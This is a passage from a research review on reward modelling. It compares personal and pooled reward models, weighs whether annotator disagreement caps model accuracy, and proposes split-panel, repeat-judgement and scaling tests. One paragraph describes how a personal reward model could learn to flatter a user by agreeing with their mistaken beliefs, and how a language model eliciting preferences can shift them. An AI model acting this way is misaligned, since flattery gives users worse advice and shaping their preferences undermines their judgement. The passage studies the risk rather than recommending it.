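Separate models for individual people have had mixed results in small studies. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 participants whether a simulated apple farmer behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, either separately for each participant or on everyone's labels together:

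| Task and type of network | Personal models | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful farming, simple network | 59% | 48% |
| Car accidents, simple network | 79% | 77% |
| Car accidents, network that reads images | 67% | 77% |

The farming scores are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50 percent. The personal models scored 11 points higher than the pooled model, which had 21 times as much data. In the car study, personal models scored two points higher than the pooled model with one network, well within the uncertainty of the results, and ten points lower with the other. The image-reading network needed more examples than one person provided. The participants also agreed more about accidents (a kappa of 0.46) than about respect (0.34), which made pooling more useful.

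Blair and colleagues attribute the disagreement about respect to fundamental differences in values rather than noise. Participants did describe different criteria. One cared only about whether the farmer stayed on its own land, while others used as many as seven features. But a kappa of 0.34 indicates some shared judgement, which an ideal pooled model should have learned, so conflicting values can't fully explain why the pooled network failed to beat guessing.

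The researchers also tried a method that needs less data. A language model discussed a few examples with each participant and suggested criteria, then used the conversation to judge new cases. It scored 68 percent in the farming study, nine points more than a similar method without the discussion. In the car study it scored 65 percent, 12 points more than the version without discussion but still well below the pooled networks. Neither study involved chatbot answers, and all participants came from one university, so the size of the gain for ordinary preference learning is uncertain.

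*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), uses annotators' identities to estimate how reliable each one is, rather than to personalize answers. The method assumes that each pair has one true preference, infers it from the votes, and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The team reports better results than with standard training. Like the filters described earlier, however, the method can rate annotators as unreliable because they have a minority taste.

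### When personal models are the wrong solution

Personal reward models need data about each user. A new user has provided none, and a person who chooses inconsistently must provide many more labels. Grouping users with similar tastes lets a model pool their data, but people within a group may still disagree. Developers also have to store each person's preferences, which on some questions reveal their politics, religion or health.

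A personal model could also learn to flatter. If a user rewards answers that agree with their mistaken beliefs, a model trained only on that user's choices has no other annotators' labels to correct it. It would predict the user's choices more accurately while giving worse advice. Collecting preferences through conversation can also change them. In the farming study, several participants revised their idea of respect after the language model suggested new criteria. Such reflection may improve their judgement, but it also lets the model influence the preferences it is supposed to learn.

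Some questions need one rule for everyone. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A user who wants detailed help with a violent crime may have a stable preference, but other people would bear the consequences. Developers can adapt an answer's length and tone to the user and still apply the same safety rule to everyone. If 60 percent of people support that rule and 40 percent want a different one, knowing who is asking won't raise the share who get the rule they want.

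## Tests that would support or refute a fixed ceiling

If annotator disagreement sets a fixed ceiling, models should stop improving near the disagreement rate no matter what developers change. Other explanations for a plateau predict that particular changes will help, so researchers can tell the explanations apart by making those changes one at a time.

### Four explanations and what they predict

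The fixed-ceiling hypothesis, taken from Ball, is that a model's error cannot fall below the rate at which annotators disagree. Huang and colleagues assume averaging noise, meaning that annotators share a preference and individual labels vary randomly around it. With stable differences, people consistently want different answers. With shared bias, most annotators make the same mistake, such as rewarding an answer with a dead link.

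In this table, a gain means the reward model more often predicts the majority choice of new annotators from the same pool, unless the cell lists another measure.

| Change | Fixed ceiling | Averaging noise | Stable differences | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels per pair | No gain | Gain | Gain, but the minority's choices stay unpredicted | Gain, but the model repeats the majority's mistakes |
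| More pairs | No gain | Gain that shrinks as excess error runs out | Gain for the majority only | Closer to annotators, no closer to the facts |
| Larger reward model | No gain, or a loss if compute amplifies noise | Gain that shrinks as excess error runs out | Gain for the majority only | Closer to annotators, no closer to the facts |
| Annotator's identity | No gain | No gain | Better prediction of each person's choices | No gain |
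| Longer policy training | Approval peaks at the same level however many labels there are | Approval peaks higher with more labels | The majority approves more, the minority less | Annotators approve more, fact-checkers less |

The clearest way to distinguish the explanations is to give the model each annotator's identity, which should improve its accuracy only if annotators differ in stable ways. If disagreement is noise that averages out, information that an annotator is careless should lower the model's confidence about that person's choice without changing its best guess. Ball attributes the ceiling to differences in people's values, in which case identity would help and the ceiling could move. Personal reward models have had mixed results so far.

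Longer policy training is a weak test by itself, because overoptimization can lower quality under any of the four explanations. Real preference data probably contain a mix of noise, stable differences and shared bias, so researchers need to measure how large each gain is.

### Splitting a panel of annotators

One test collects many votes on each pair and randomly splits the annotators into two halves. The majority choice of one half estimates the best possible prediction, and the other half's votes are used to score both that estimate and the reward model. The results would support a fixed ceiling at the agreement rate if the majority choice scored no higher than that rate and reward models of every size stopped improving there. They would count against it if the majority choice scored clearly higher, or if larger models kept getting closer to the majority choice's score.

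The split matters because scoring a majority against the same votes that produced it overstates the ceiling, which is why the published figure for a single designer was too high. Splitting the panel gives an estimate that is too low, since the majority of half a panel sometimes differs from the majority of the pool. Suppose 65 percent of the pool prefers the polite email. The majority of 13 annotators predicts the votes of the other 12 correctly about 61 percent of the time, while the majority's share of all 25 votes averages almost 66 percent. The true ceiling of 65 percent lies between these two figures.

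In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Keito Inoshita applied the split to GoEmotions, a collection of texts, each labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people. With seven emotion categories, a widely available classifier was wrong 38.8 percent of the time. Inoshita warns that a ceiling built and scored on the same labels fits their noise and can make a model look superhuman. Splitting the annotators prevents this but leaves only one or two votes in each half.

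The irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on how Inoshita estimated it. A share above 100 percent would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor, so Inoshita treats it as a warning of a faulty estimate. Every check supported only the conclusion that at least about 33 percent of the error was irreducible. The classifier could therefore be at its ceiling or far below it.

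Studies of ratings use a related method. If r is the correlation between the average ratings of two half-panels, the best possible correlation with the full panel's average is approximately

√(2r / (1 + r))

according to the standard correction in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026). Researchers usually average the estimate over many random splits.

A model's predictions can exceed the correlation between the halves, so that correlation is not the ceiling. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared how strongly answers to 21 survey questions differed by political ideology. Two random halves of the respondents correlated at 0.35, but a language model's predictions correlated with a half at 0.47. This is possible because each half contains sampling noise and the prediction does not. An error-free prediction could reach about 0.59 (√0.35)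 with a half and 0.72 with the full sample.

Averaging more ratings per item also raises this kind of ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates the reliability of a single rating of how safe a street looks at 0.138, where 1 would mean no noise. At that reliability, the general form of the same correction gives a highest possible correlation of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.73 with the average of seven and 0.94 with the average of fifty.

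The design can also show that a model has not reached the ceiling. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), models predicted how people feel when they look at pictures. The best model reached at least 98 percent of the estimated human ceiling for joy, sadness, disgust and pleasantness, but only 56 to 68 percent for arousal, or how stirring a picture is. The paper's ceiling, the correlation between halves, is too low, so the model had more room to improve than these percentages suggest.

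### Which data sets have enough annotators

For chat answers, nobody appears to have published a full split-panel test on reward models of several sizes. The best data for such a test come from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which 25 people judged each of 500 pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger collection in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), preference data with several identifiable annotators are scarce.

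| Data set | Size | Annotators | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Hivemind* | 500 pairs from 50 prompts | 25 per pair | Split-panel test |
| Community Alignment | 2,582 prompts | At least 10 per prompt | Split-panel and identity tests |
| HPSv2 test set | 400 prompts with nine generated images each | 10 per prompt | Split-panel test for images |
| TASTE | 4,320 pairs of designs | 5 per pair | Rough estimate of the ceiling |
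| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 per pair | Comparing crowdworkers with experts |
| HelpSteer2, individual votes | About 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 per pair | Training on individual votes |

The 500 pairs are enough to test a reward model but not to train one. A model's accuracy in predicting the majority's choice would have a standard error of about two percentage points, or more if pairs from the same prompt resemble each other. The prompts are also deliberately open-ended, so the ceiling may be lower than for ordinary requests. In Community Alignment, the reported overlap is in prompts, so researchers would have to select the cases where annotators also saw the same answers.

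Collections with few votes per pair are much less useful for this test. Three raters cannot show how disagreement is spread, and splitting MultiPref's four raters in half leaves only two in each group. *Whose Gold?* reports that MultiPref's two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of pairs, counting ties as a separate verdict, so groups of two would often have no majority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains reward models to match vote shares, notes that many public data sets lack overlapping annotators.

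Filtering can make a data set unsuitable for these tests even if it began with enough votes. The processed versions of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) and HelpSteer2-Preference keep only the three judgements of each pair that agree most. PRISM is also unsuitable, because no two people rated the same item.

### Asking the same people again

A repeat test requires several people to judge the same pairs twice, far enough apart that they forget their first choices. If they contradict themselves much less often than they contradict each other, giving a model the annotator's identity should raise the ceiling. If the two rates are about equal, the ceiling applies even to a model with that information.

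*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes part of this design. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. Agreement was 73.9 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes were not reversals.

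The paper's reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the choices in pairs where one answer was much better. Self-agreement on such pairs was 73.9 percent, which by the bounds derived earlier puts the ceiling for a model fitted to the individual person between roughly 74 and 85 percent. The reward model may therefore have more than ten points left to gain. The range is uncertain because it rests on only 46 repeated judgements of this kind.

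Participants judged answers to their own past questions, so the study can't be used to compare disagreement within and between people. Apparently, no one has yet run the full design on ordinary chat preferences.

Zhu and colleagues looked for stable differences without repeating questions. For each design prompt, they checked whether the majority's preferences among four images formed a cycle. Random votes from five designers would produce a cycle on 21 percent of prompts, but the observed rates ranged from 6 to 15 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers did not form opposing groups.

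A low cycle rate rules out only groups whose rankings combine into cycles. Suppose three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and two rank them D, C, B, A. The majority follows the three designers on every pair, so there is no cycle, even though the panel consists of two opposed groups. Repeated judgements would be a better test for such groups.

### Adding known kinds of disagreement

Researchers can also start with labels they treat as correct and add a known amount of noise. If 30 percent of labels are reversed at random, two labels for the same pair disagree 42 percent of the time. If the noise averages out, the sample-size formula from earlier predicts that about 62,500 of these labels are as useful as 10,000 correct ones. If there is a fixed ceiling, no number of noisy labels would be as useful as the correct ones. The test labels must be kept free of added noise, because no model can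 predict labels with this much noise correctly more than 70 percent of the time.

Stable differences between annotators can produce the same 42 percent disagreement. In a simulated pool, 70 percent of annotators could always choose the original answer and 30 percent always the opposite. With one anonymous label per pair, these data would look exactly like random noise, but knowing who gave each label would make every choice predictable. If all annotators instead shared a bias and wrongly preferred the longer answer on 30 percent of pairs, they would never disagree, and the model would learn the mistake.

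An experiment that compared all three cases at several model sizes would show which kind of error grows with scale, but no one seems to have run it yet. Researchers have tested the random-noise case several times, and most results favor averaging. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, found continued gains, though only with small reward models.

### Comparing a fitted floor with a measured ceiling

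A scaling curve can include a constant for the error that remains with unlimited data:

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b describe how quickly the remaining error shrinks. Researchers would fit the curve to reward models trained on increasing amounts of data, then compare the floor with the irreducible error measured on a separate panel. A match would mean that the labels limit the model. For the fixed-ceiling hypothesis to hold, the floor would also have to equal the disagreement rate. A floor well above the measured irreducible error would point to another cause, such as the model's design or a mismatch between annotators.

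The comparison requires a wide range of data sizes, as Ball's results show. Ball trained DPO on majority votes from five annotators and counted how often the model's outputs broke explicit rules. With 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the data, the violation rates were 17.8, 15.2, 13.6 and 13.1 percent. A curve with a floor of 12 percent fits these results closely, but a curve that eventually falls to zero also comes within 0.8 points of each result. The standard deviation between training runs was 1.6 points, so these results can't distinguish the two curves. At ten times the full dataset, the curve with a floor predicts a violation rate of 12.2 percent, and the curve that falls to zero predicts 9.6 percent.

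Ball's evidence of a plateau is a training run in which DPO's violation rate levelled off at about 10 percent. More training steps on the same comparisons add no new labels, so the run doesn't show what more data would do. Rule violations also don't measure annotators' choices, and a rate of 10 or 13 percent is far below the 30 to 50 percent at which Ball says preference learning should stop. Ball reports fitted floors of 5.2 and 2.3 percent for CAPE, the proposed method based on explicit requirements, but none for DPO.

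Interpreting other plateaus also requires an independent estimate of the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues tested three versions of the same general-purpose model, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on the designers' preferences. The models matched the majority of five designers 53.0, 53.9 and 53.6 percent of the time. Agreement barely changed with model size, but the ceiling estimated earlier from the designers' votes is between 70 and 81 percent, so disagreement cannot explain the plateau.

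No study seems to have fitted a floor for reward models and compared it with a separately measured annotator ceiling.

### Asking fresh annotators to judge stronger policies

The most direct test is to train policies with increasing amounts of computation and have people who did not label the training data compare the policies' answers. Researchers would repeat this with reward models trained on different numbers of labels. If the highest approval rate stayed the same as labels were added, that would support a fixed ceiling. If it rose with more labels while annotators still disagreed at the same rate on a fixed set of pairs, that would be evidence against a fixed ceiling.

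The fresh annotators should come from the same pool, and each should judge several policies so that researchers can see whether some people like the answers less as training continues. Experts with time to check facts should judge the same answers separately. If ordinary annotators' approval rose while experts' ratings fell, that would reveal a shared bias among the annotators that more votes from the same pool would not expose.

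In Ball's results, DPO alone won 52.4 percent of preference comparisons, while DPO after CAPE training won 63.7 percent. If both runs used the same preference data and judges, annotator disagreement cannot have capped the win rate at 52.4 percent, because a better starting policy raised it by about 11 points.

Nobody appears to have run the full design. The scaling experiments described earlier mostly used a gold reward in place of people. Cost is probably one reason. Reliably distinguishing a 60 percent approval rate from a 63 percent one takes about 4,000 judgements per policy, which would cost roughly $20,000 to $60,000 at the $5 to $15 per comparison that Ball gives.
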